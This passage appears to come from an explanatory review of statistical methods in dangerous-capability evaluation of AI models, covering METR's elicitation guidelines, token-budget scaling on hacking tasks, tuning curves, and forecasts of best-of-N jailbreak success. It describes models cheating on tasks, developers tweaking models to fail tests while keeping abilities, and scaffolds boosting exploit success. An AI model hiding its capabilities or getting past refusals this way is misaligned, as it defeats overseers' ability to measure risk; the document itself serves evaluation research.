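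The proof requires the tasks to be independent draws from one population, with the same pass-or-fail marking for selection and audit. The parent must be the model with the highest score, under a fixed rule for ties. Before seeing the panel results, the developer must also decide how she would update each candidate. Chen and Li show what can happen if she decides afterwards, using two possible updates that are each exactly as good as the parent. On a panel of 19 tasks, either update alone passes 2.8% of the time, but the one that scores higher on the panel passes 5.3% of the time.

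The tests used small language models that inflected Finnish and Turkish words or classified bank customers' questions. Half of the updates used balanced training data, and the other half used narrow or repetitive data meant to cause forgetting or overfitting. Any budget left after the old tasks went to new ones.

| Audit | Banking: balanced updates accepted | Banking: narrow updates accepted | Inflection: balanced updates accepted | Inflection: narrow updates accepted |
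|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reused and fresh tasks | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 26 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Fresh tasks only | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 28 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Accept any measured gain | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 32 of 32 | 4 of 32 |

The one narrow update that the reuse method accepted scored 1.9 points above its parent on a separate test. Compared with always updating, the method raised final accuracy by 16.8 points on banking and 1.9 on inflection. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the fresh audit's on both tasks, higher on one and lower on the other. Reuse did better in 112 earlier inflection experiments, where it accepted 99 updates and the fresh audit accepted 86, for an average accuracy gain of one point. Reuse also allowed audits to stop earlier, since an audit can end once no remaining result could change the decision. In replays of the banking tests, this saved an average of 96 of 256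 model runs, compared with 48 for the fresh audit.

Chen and Li's theorem is about upgrades, and applying it to safety is an inference. It seems to carry over when a company wants to show that a new safeguard beats the one it selected earlier. Luck inflates the old safeguard's score and makes an improvement harder to show, so the comparison errs on the safe side, provided the company designed the new safeguard before seeing the old results. The same kind of comparison is hazardous for dangerous capabilities. If an evaluator subtracts the old model's inflated best score from the new model's score, a real increase in hacking ability will look too small, and a test that seldom accepts false gains doesn't protect against missing real ones. The evaluator would do better to rerun the old model's winning configuration on fresh tasks.

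## The case that the reported maximum is too low

A statistical correction covers only the configurations that the evaluator ran. Evaluators who regard the maximum as a floor worry about untested configurations, such as a scaffold written six months later, a fine-tune made by someone who stole the weights, or the same agent with twenty times as many tokens. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. An evaluator who sees 2 successes on 50 tasks at the smaller budget gets an exact 95% upper limit of 12%. That limit accounts for chance only at the smaller budget, so it can be far below the success rate that a user with more tokens achieves.

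### METR's guidelines

METR published the fullest early statement of this view in its March 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation. It wanted a score that reflected what people could get out of a model with a moderate amount of further work, without making the evaluator do all that work first. METR also hoped that active elicitation would make it harder for a developer to tweak a model so that it fails the specific test tasks but keeps the underlying ability.

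The evaluator begins by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it the best available scaffold. If there are several versions of the model or the scaffold, she has to use the highest-performing one. She then reads the failures on a development suite and sorts them into three types:

- *Spurious failures* have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The agent's code may cut off the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its tokens unspent.
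- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
- *Trade-offs* have an easy fix for one task that may do harm on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that never checks will make more mistakes.

The evaluator improves the agent until no spurious failures remain on the development suite and she has dealt with every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, she may stop after dealing with the five most important. Then she runs the separate test suite. If a spurious failure occurs there, she can fix it and rerun the task, patch it and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures count as failures. She can treat trade-offs as spurious, or fix them on the development suite and accept those that remain.

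Rerunning a failed task can give a very different score from counting it as a success. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of tasks on average, but a bug ruins a fifth of its runs, so it scores 24%. Rerunning the ruined tasks brings the average back to 30%, while counting them as successes gives 44%. Rerunning is safe only if the evaluator correctly identifies which failures the bug caused. If there is no bug and the evaluator reruns a fifth of the ordinary failures, the score rises from 30% to about 34%, because failures get a second chance while lucky successes are not retested.

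The evaluator finally declares that she knows of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that any safety margin she used is large enough. METR recommended checking these declarations afterwards by asking another team to try to beat the score and by comparing the projected performance with what the model later achieved.

METR addressed luck separately. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, METR's companion protocol requires the evaluator either to rerun all the tasks, with a correction for stopping early, or to treat the model as above the threshold.

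METR had not yet tried the scheme in a full evaluation, or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure behave differently. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### What METR does now

METR now summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure that keeps much of the 2024 scheme. Staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set. They check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. The procedure does not raise the score to allow for later elicitation.

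METR considers its time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and recent models have reached that range. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR judged the model from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend instead of relying on either figure.

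Evidence from inside companies has also become more important. METR staff examined confidential material for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

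### Adding a safety margin

A *safety margin* is an amount the evaluator adds to the score, before comparing it with a threshold, to allow for improvements that other people may find later. Under METR's companion protocol, the margin depends on the decision being made, so a company that plans to publish a model's weights has to allow for what outsiders could add by fine-tuning.

An evaluator can estimate a margin from past gains:

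1. Score an older model with the elicitation methods available when it came out.
2. Score the same model on the same tasks with the methods people have developed since.
3. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the gain.
4. Add that gain to the new model's score.

In a similar 2024 study of agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, METR found that OpenAI's post-training had raised performance by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR's own changes to prompts and tools gave smaller gains that were not statistically significant. An evaluator using these results would have needed a large margin for further training by the developer, but perhaps only a small one for an outsider who could change only the prompt and tools.

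The margin also depends on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or in odds. Suppose better elicitation raised an old model's score from 30% to 56%. Adding the same 26 points to new models at 85% and 2% gives an impossible 111% and 28%. But the old model's gain also tripled its odds of success, and doing the same for the new models gives about 94% and 6%. The two methods differ most for models with very low scores, which are the ones an evaluator is most likely to clear.

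Another scale is a technique's *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* explains this scale and summarises research from 2023 on techniques that improve a finished model, including tools, prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. The scale lets an evaluator compare techniques across tests, but she still has to convert the result into a score on her own suite.

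A fixed margin goes out of date because newer models can use methods that did little for older ones. Until late 2025, many models levelled off quickly on hacking tasks, so an evaluator would have measured little benefit from a larger token budget. AISI then found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Falling prices have a similar effect, because the same adversary can afford more tokens each year.

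*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that the largest useful token budget grows over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. A margin that adds points for each tenfold increase in tokens may therefore stay valid longer than one that adds a fixed number of points, but the evaluator would still have to keep updating how many tenfold increases to allow for.

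### What larger token budgets revealed

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published results from their private hacking tasks, run with unusually large budgets of up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. AISI's agents used *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of a run with a summary so that the model can keep going. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of its tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so a lone amateur could afford many.

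McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended this work to other fields. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with one simple scaffold and allowed up to 999 answers per run. Each model attempted every task ten times. Five runs gave feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the other five only confirmed that the answer had been saved. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the highest level that published evaluations typically use.

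| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
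| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, reports larger gains for software. Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, and by about 22% on the mathematics and expert questions (where the exam stopped at 5 million). The software figures differ mainly because the starting budgets differ. Some published evaluations already allow 7 or 16 million tokens and so capture most of the gain, but an evaluator who stops at 1 million misses it.

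On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. But a flat curve for one long run doesn't rule out gains from using the tokens differently. When McFadyen and colleagues counted a HealthBench answer as a success if it scored above the median, splitting the tokens into ten separate runs and counting only the best answer raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. A user without the physicians' marking scheme might not be able to tell which of the ten answers was best.

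AISI also tracks a time horizon for hacking, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, used a limit of 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable, and acknowledged that this understated the models' abilities. In July, AISI estimated the horizon at several token limits, counting a run as a success only if it succeeded within the limit. For the best current models, the horizon was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, enough to shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9.

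A tight token budget first hides a model's ability to do the longest tasks. Across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens used in any successful run rose roughly in proportion to the time a human would need. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Human time is only a rough guide to the tokens needed, though. On 500 software tasks, *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that about 7% of those rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour.

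Larger token budgets and specialised scaffolds don't always help. In February 2026, METR compared its own simple scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. Neither produced a significantly longer time horizon on METR's software tasks. Raising the budget for Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result. These tests used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and the later models in AISI's tests may make better use of extra tokens.

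### Why a rising curve makes the score a lower bound

AISI calls a plot of score against token budget a *capability curve*. Let S(B) be the share of runs that succeed within B tokens. A run that succeeds within 10 million tokens has also succeeded within 50 million, so S(B) can't fall as B grows. The true score at the evaluator's limit is therefore a lower bound on the true score at any larger budget, for the same model and scaffold. If the curve is still rising at that limit, some of the unfinished runs would probably have succeeded with more tokens, which would have raised the score.

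McFadyen and colleagues measure how fast a curve is rising at the limit:

growth at the limit = [S(limit) − S(limit/2)] / log₁₀ 2

This measure converts the gain from the last doubling of tokens into points per tenfold increase. For example, a score that rose from 60.0% to 60.6% in the last doubling is growing at 2 points per tenfold increase. A rate below 1 point counts as a plateau. All six models were above that threshold on Terminal-Bench, as were all ten models tested on AISI's 71 *capture-the-flag* tasks, in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden string.

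The argument assumes that a later mistake can't undo an earlier success. That is true when the task is to capture a flag, but someone who asks for a written answer has to know when to stop. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the first or last answer instead of the best one, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

The result also depends on whether the agent is told its budget. An agent told it has 50 million tokens may explore slowly, while one told it has 2.5 million might take a quicker route. In that case, estimating the small-budget score by cutting off the long runs at 2.5 million tokens would make that score too low and exaggerate the gain from a larger budget.

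### How much of the rise could be luck

However, a curve of maxima also rises by luck. In the earlier example of equally good configurations, each with a true score of 30% on 50 tasks, the best observed score averages 37.5% after five configurations, 42% after twenty and 46% after a hundred, even though none is better than the first. An evaluator who took this rise as a sign of missed capability would add a safety margin to a score that was already too high.

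AISI's compute curves are much less exposed to this problem because each curve follows a single scaffold and averages over its runs. The scores at every budget also come from the same runs and tasks, so an easy set of tasks tends to raise the whole curve. If extra tokens never led to a success, the curve would be flat in every sample.

Chance still affects the size of the gain, because another set of tasks might benefit more or less from extra tokens. The average gain on any one task must lie between 0 and 1, so with n independent tasks and an average gain of g, the standard error is at most about √(g(1 − g)/n). For the 11.9-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam, this limit is 3.2 points, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain most of the gain. For the 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath, measured on only twelve problems, the limit is 9.3 points, so that result is weak evidence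 on its own.

Crediting the best of many answers can also inflate the score through grading errors. A language model grades Humanity's Last Exam, and each extra answer gives it another chance to pass a wrong one. If it passed 1% of wrong answers, there would be an 11% chance that it passed at least one in a dozen. McFadyen and colleagues checked whether grading errors were driving the gains from parallel runs and concluded that they were not. The gain on the exam was 15.5 points when the model being tested learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when it didn't. The smaller figure is more relevant to an adversary who can't check answers.

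The finding that 8% of hacking tasks needed more than 10 million tokens is less precise. The suite has 71 tasks, so 8% is about six of them, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 3% to 18%. Some of those six may not need more than 10 million tokens. If a model solves a task within 10 million tokens in 20% of its runs, there is a 33% chance that none of five runs will do so, and a single later success would then make the task appear to need a larger budget. AISI says its samples are large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

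McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solvable by a model only if at least two runs solve it, to reduce the effect of lucky solves when they compare models. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each run, it has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in five runs, but only a 2% chance of solving it two or more times.

The increase in the time horizon from 2 to 14 hours is too large to dismiss, but the exact figures are uncertain. In May, AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour estimate comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data. A sevenfold increase can also represent a large or small gain in capability, depending on the starting point. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that on METR's software tasks, difficulty for AI hardly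 changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time beyond that. If hacking tasks behave similarly, going from 2 to 14 hours is a substantial improvement, but going from 3 to 21 minutes would be a small one.

An evaluator can separate the two effects by choosing a scaffold on development tasks, freezing it, and plotting its curve on held-out tasks up to the largest budget available. This can take a lot of compute, since some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops repeating tasks once an estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, the tool avoided 57% to 97% of the planned runs. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single success may be what a dangerous-capability test is meant to detect. AISI is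 also developing ways to forecast high-budget scores from lower-budget runs.

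## The case that the unsearched part can be estimated

A safety margin based on older models ignores the spread of scores across the configurations the evaluator tried on the new model. If forty configurations all score between 28% and 32%, another one like them is unlikely to reach 60%. Researchers have turned this intuition into forecasts, mostly for tuning the settings of a training run or for estimating how often a model gives a rare kind of answer. They treat the tried and untried configurations as random draws from the same pool.

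### How likely a longer search is to win

Random drawing is enough for some results, whatever the scores look like. Suppose the evaluator draws T configurations. Each has a chance of 1 − q of falling outside the pool's top share q, so

chance that the best of T is in the top q = 1 − (1 − q)^T

If T = 59 configurations are drawn at random from the pool, the chance that at least one has a true score in the top q = 5% is just over 95%. Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2016) call this the rule of 59 in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*. The configuration that measured highest may still rank below the top 5% on true score.

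The same reasoning gives the chance that other people will find a better configuration than the evaluator did. If the evaluator draws n configurations and others draw N more, each of the N + n is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the best one is among the others' draws is N/(N + n). If the evaluator tests 50 configurations and 5,000 users each try one, that chance is 99%. She would have to test 95,000 to bring it down to 5%.

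These results bound a configuration's rank in the pool but not its score. If every true score in the pool lies between 30% and 31%, the 5,000 users will almost certainly find a better configuration than the evaluator did, but they will gain less than a percentage point. Suppose instead that one configuration in a thousand scores 80% and the rest score about 30%. The evaluator would miss all the high-scoring configurations in her 50 draws 95% of the time, so her results would usually look much the same as in the first pool. There is a 99% chance that at least one of the 5,000 users would find one.

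An evaluator with several pools, such as families of scaffolds, must also decide how to divide her draws among them. In an example from Nishihara and colleagues, restated in scores, one pool always gives 50% and another gives 100% a quarter of the time and zero otherwise. With two draws, the best score averages 50% if both come from the steady pool, 44% if both come from the erratic one, and 62.5% if one comes from each. With three draws, the erratic pool alone averages 58%, while the steady pool alone still gives 50%. Nishihara and colleagues prove that no strategy is sure to do as well as always drawing from the best pool. With K pools, a strategy may need about K times as many draws to match that result.

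### Tuning curves

To forecast a score, the evaluator has to estimate how scores are distributed in the pool. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting the expected best score against the number of configurations tried, a plot now known as a *tuning curve*. It needs no new runs. With B scores sorted from lowest to highest, the estimate for a search of k configurations is

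expected best of k = sum over i of score(i) × [(i/B)^k − ((i − 1)/B)^k]

The bracketed term is the probability that score i is the highest of k draws with replacement from the B scores. For five configurations that scored 20%, 24%, 30%, 36% and 50%, the expected highest of two draws is 37.8%.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that this estimate is too low on average, because the same configuration can be drawn twice. They instead average over sets with no repeated configurations. In the example, averaging over the ten possible pairs gives 39.2%.

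Neither estimate can exceed the highest score already seen, and when k equals B, the unbiased estimate equals the reported maximum. A tuning curve therefore tends to flatten towards its right-hand end even if much better configurations exist, so the flattening isn't evidence that the search is complete. AISI's token-budget curves don't have this ceiling, because they plot success rates rather than maxima. Dodge and colleagues make no claim about searches longer than the one they ran.

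The curve also needs error bars, and the ordinary bootstrap gives bad ones. In simulations by Tang and colleagues with 50 configurations, 95% bootstrap intervals for the expected best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, construct valid bands as follows:

1. Sort the n measured scores. For any continuous distribution of scores, the share of the pool at or below the i-th lowest score follows a known distribution, Beta(i, n + 1 − i).
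2. Take an interval from each of these distributions, and widen them all together until they hold simultaneously with the chosen confidence. This gives a lower and an upper band for F(y), the share of the pool that scores y or less.
3. Raise both bands to the power k, because the best of k draws is at most y only if all k are.
4. Find the median of each resulting distribution. These two medians are the limits for the typical best score after k draws.

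The upper limit soon becomes uninformative as k grows. An evaluator who samples 50 configurations has a 5% chance of missing the highest-scoring 6% (nearly) of the pool entirely. If she does miss them, a new search of just twelve draws would probably include one, and she can't tell from her data how high it would score. Because the bands hold for all values of k at once, their upper limit becomes uninformative at even smaller k. Lourie and colleagues found that at 80% confidence, bounding the typical best of k draws takes about 6.25 times k configurations. By that rule, 50 configurations are enough for a search of eight draws, and a search of 5,000 would need more than 31,000.

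### Fitting the best possible score

Going beyond the highest observed score requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, derive one for *hyperparameters*, the settings of a training run, such as the learning rate. Close to the best settings, the average score falls away roughly as a quadratic function, like the ground around a smooth hilltop. The settings within a distance d of the best possible score E then fill an ellipsoid, and its volume grows as a power of d:

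share of the pool with an average score above E − d = (d/w)^(g/2)

Here w sets the scale, and g is the effective number of settings that matter. Without noise, the typical gap between the best of k draws and E shrinks in proportion to k^(−2/g). Ten times as many draws shrink the gap to a tenth of its size if g is 2, about a third if g is 4, and just over half if g is 8.

A measured score also varies with the random seed of the training run, so the model adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The researcher chooses a threshold above which the scores seem to follow this form, then fits E, w, g and σ to the scores above it. Without the noise term, the fitted E would have to be at least as high as the highest score, even though a lucky run can score above the true E.

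Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 models for each of three tasks: pretraining a small language model, fine-tuning a text classifier and training an image classifier. The formula closely fitted the best 34% to 57% of runs. They also retrained image classifiers 128 times at each of several quality levels. The repeated scores followed a bell curve except at the worst settings, and their spread was constant across the better settings.

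To imitate a search of practical size, the researchers used 48 of the runs for each task to predict the rest of the curve. The bands that assume nothing about the tail became trivial after eight draws, while the fitted bands continued past 48. The fitted bands contained the true curve whenever the assumption-free ones did. That is encouraging, but three samples are too few to show whether 80% bands contain the true curve 80% of the time. The researchers also chose the thresholds by eye, and the central forecasts did little more than smooth the observed curve.

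The theory may apply to elicitation settings that vary smoothly, such as sampling temperature. It is harder to apply to scaffolds. Giving an agent a command line is an abrupt change, so the scores of agents without one may not predict the best score with one.

### The spread across a list of prompts

Testing many configurations on every task is expensive. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduce the cost with a method called PromptEval, which gives each prompt only some of the questions and predicts the remaining results. In its simplest form, it assumes

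chance that prompt i answers question j correctly = 1 / (1 + exp(−(quality of i − difficulty of j)))

PromptEval uses every answer to estimate both a prompt's quality and a question's difficulty, so a prompt isn't underrated just because it happened to get hard questions. More elaborate versions also use the prompts' wording, so that answers to one prompt help estimate the quality of similar prompts. PromptEval then estimates each prompt's score on the full set of questions and computes the quantiles of those scores.

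On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the method estimated the distribution of scores across 100 prompt templates using only as many answers as it takes to run two templates in full. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the 95th percentile as the score an expert prompt engineer could achieve. Estimating the middle of the distribution took only 200 answers, less than 1% of those needed to run every template in full, but the extreme quantiles, which matter most to a safety evaluator, took more. The method also covers only prompts on the list, and Maia Polo and colleagues leave extending it to newly generated prompts to future work.

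They also ran 15 open models with all 100 templates. Within a subject, the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points. Some of that difference may be luck. Subjects average about 250 questions, so at 60% accuracy the standard error is about 3 points. If 100 templates were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the highest and lowest scores would still be about 7 points apart.

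### Extending the line through the ten highest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast whether a behaviour that testers hardly ever see will appear once a model receives far more requests. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour. This is more informative than a single pass or fail, because prompts with chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000 would probably both fail a single trial. The forecast has four steps:

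1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test prompts.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them against the logarithm of their rank. The highest stands for one prompt in m, the next for two in m, and so on.
4. Extend the line to one prompt in n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use.

On this line, every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries, and the best of 1,000 prompts works once in 1,000 tries. In base 10, −log p falls from 4 to 3, so the factor is 0.75. The next two values are 2.25 and about 1.69, so the best of 10,000 prompts should work about once in 180 tries, and the best of 100,000 about once in 49.

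The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, which describes the highest of many random draws. The theory allows three kinds of tail, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel, the one that gives a straight line on this scale. Ten points are too few to confirm that assumption.

Most of their tests concerned requests for harmful information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for as many as 90,000, an extrapolation of up to almost three orders of magnitude. The forecast probability for the best prompt was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, which is a useful improvement for a safety test over the 72% for a simpler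 method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Those tests mostly used the probability of one exact text, which is usually tiny and can be computed without sampling. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, forecasts of the best prompt's probability missed by 17 percentage points on average. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether that probability would exceed 50%. Jones and colleagues add that they only studied increasing the number of prompts, while real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model.

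### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

An adversary can also repeat an attempt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts gets past a model's refusals. This is pass@N applied to refusals. Their method, SABER, assumes that the success probability of a single attempt varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The share of requests that still fail after N attempts is then approximately

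C × N^(−a), where C = Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The parameter a describes how many requests have success probabilities close to zero. When a is small there are many of them, and more attempts help slowly. With a = 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the share that fails.

In practice, Feng and colleagues start from the failure rate after n attempts, which they have measured:

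failures after N attempts = failures after n attempts × (n/N)^a

If 25% of requests have resisted 100 attempts and a is 0.3, about 12.5% should resist 1,000.

They tested 159 requests on all twelve combinations of three attack methods, two models and two graders. From 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A naive method that treats each observed success rate as exact was off by 12.04 points, mainly because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. A request that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average would still show no successes in 100 attempts about 90% of the time.

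SABER's forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve combinations, by up to 6 percentage points. Several success rates were already close to 100%, where large errors are hardly possible, and the extrapolation was only tenfold. The forecasts are still useful because single attempts can mislead. In one comparison, the method that was less successful on the first attempt was more successful by the fifteenth.

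Over longer ranges, the model's assumptions determine the forecast. A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the forecast eventually approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of requests can never succeed, so the forecast levels off at 1 − π. But after a hundred failures, it is hard to tell a request that never works from one that works once in 10,000 tries. Both versions may therefore fit the data about equally well, even though they give different forecasts for a very persistent adversary.

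### When the next configurations come from a different pool

When people search deliberately, past draws are no longer a reliable guide to future ones. Suppose an engineer improves a scaffold over ten rounds, raising its score steadily from 10% to 40%. If the rounds were random draws, the eleventh version would have a 1 in 11 chance of being the best so far. Its chance is probably much higher, because the engineer builds on what worked. The same formula can also exaggerate the danger. If the 5,000 users each copy one of twenty published scaffolds, they contribute at most twenty draws, and their chance of beating the best of the evaluator's 50 draws falls from 99% to 29% or less.

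An evaluator can make the assumption true for part of her search by listing prompts, tools and settings, combining them at random, and keeping the results separate from those of hand-built configurations. A forecast from the random results then describes what people would find if they searched the same list in the same way, but not what they would find if they added to it.

New techniques are a more serious problem. Suppose every scaffold on the list lacks a command line, the scores range from 5% to 12%, and the fitted endpoint is 13%. That endpoint could be correct for the pool and still be far below the 50% that the model reaches with a command line. Drawing more scaffolds from the old pool would not reveal the error.

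The tests of these methods don't address this problem, because in each one the data for making the forecast and the data for checking it came from the same pool. Lourie and colleagues drew 48 runs from the 1,024 they were trying to predict, and Jones and colleagues divided one set of generated prompts. A harder test would forecast the best score using only the configurations available on a certain date, then compare the forecast with what people achieved on the same model a year later. Having another team try to beat the reported score, as METR suggests, would provide a similar check sooner.

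### Noise that looks like room for improvement

Even within one pool, luck spreads out the measured scores, and the evaluator can mistake that spread for real differences between configurations. In the earlier example of twenty equally good configurations, luck alone gave the measured scores a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the evaluator fits a bell curve to those scores and extends it to 5,000 configurations, she will forecast a best score of about 54%, although every true score is 30%.

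The same thing happens with elicitation probabilities estimated by sampling. If 1,000 prompts each work 2% of the time and the evaluator samples 100 answers from each, the highest-scoring prompt will typically succeed about eight times by chance. A line fitted through the ten highest scores would then predict even better prompts in a larger set, although none exist.

SABER avoids this mistake by fitting the Beta distribution to the number of successes and attempts for each request, and not to the observed success rates. The fit therefore allows for the chance variation that a hundred attempts would produce anyway. The σ that Lourie and colleagues estimate similarly accounts for variation between training runs. An evaluator can also remove luck in the choice of tasks from the spread:

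1. Split the tasks at random into two halves, keeping related tasks together, and score every configuration on both.
2. Calculate the covariance between the two sets of scores across configurations. A configuration's luck on one half is independent of its luck on the other, so on average only real differences contribute.
3. Use this covariance as the variance of the true scores, and forecast from that smaller spread.

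Suppose twenty configurations average 30% on 50 tasks, and their scores have a standard deviation of 9 points. Extrapolating from that spread gives a forecast of 63% for the best of 5,000 configurations. If luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the true scores have a standard deviation of about 6.2 points (variances subtract, so 9² − 6.5² ≈ 6.2²), and the forecast falls to 53%.

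The forecast is still imprecise after the noise is removed. Twenty configurations give only a rough estimate of the spread, and changing the observed variance by one standard error moves the forecast to 43% or 60%. These figures also assume that the true scores follow a bell curve. Twenty scores can't rule out a pool where the true scores stop at 45%, or where one configuration in a thousand reaches 80%.

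## Whether a bound is possible without naming an adversary

A forecast based on a pool of past configurations doesn't cover techniques that none of them used. Some researchers conclude that evaluations can only establish lower bounds on what a model can do. Others think an upper bound is possible if the evaluator specifies which adversary it covers, such as an amateur with a year and a $10,000 budget.

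### The argument that evaluations give only lower bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that no evaluation can put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Their argument has four premises:

1. A success proves that the model can do at least that much. If it answers 60% of a standard set of security questions, it will probably answer about 60% of similar ones.
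2. After a failure, no principled method can tell the evaluator whether she has elicited everything the model can do. More training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might turn the failure into a success.
3. This has happened. In a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a type of memory flaw. With a scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.
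4. A model can pick up missing skills during a task from the material in front of it, so low scores on the separate parts of a dangerous task don't rule out the whole.

They conclude that failing to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it.

The premises are plausible, but the conclusion depends on how often a search misses a capability that exists. If a search would nearly always find the capability, a single failure is strong evidence that the model lacks it, as in Kaur's example. The CyberSecEval example shows that a simple setup can miss a great deal, but it is weak evidence about a long search by a skilled team. Evaluators can estimate how often a team's search misses by hiding a known capability in a model and asking the team to find it.

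Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put this dependence into a formula. They place dangers on a single scale and treat the highest level an evaluation detects as a lower-bound estimate of the model's true level. If the tests have the same sensitivity k all along the scale, then

chance that the estimate is too low by more than s = exp(−k × s)

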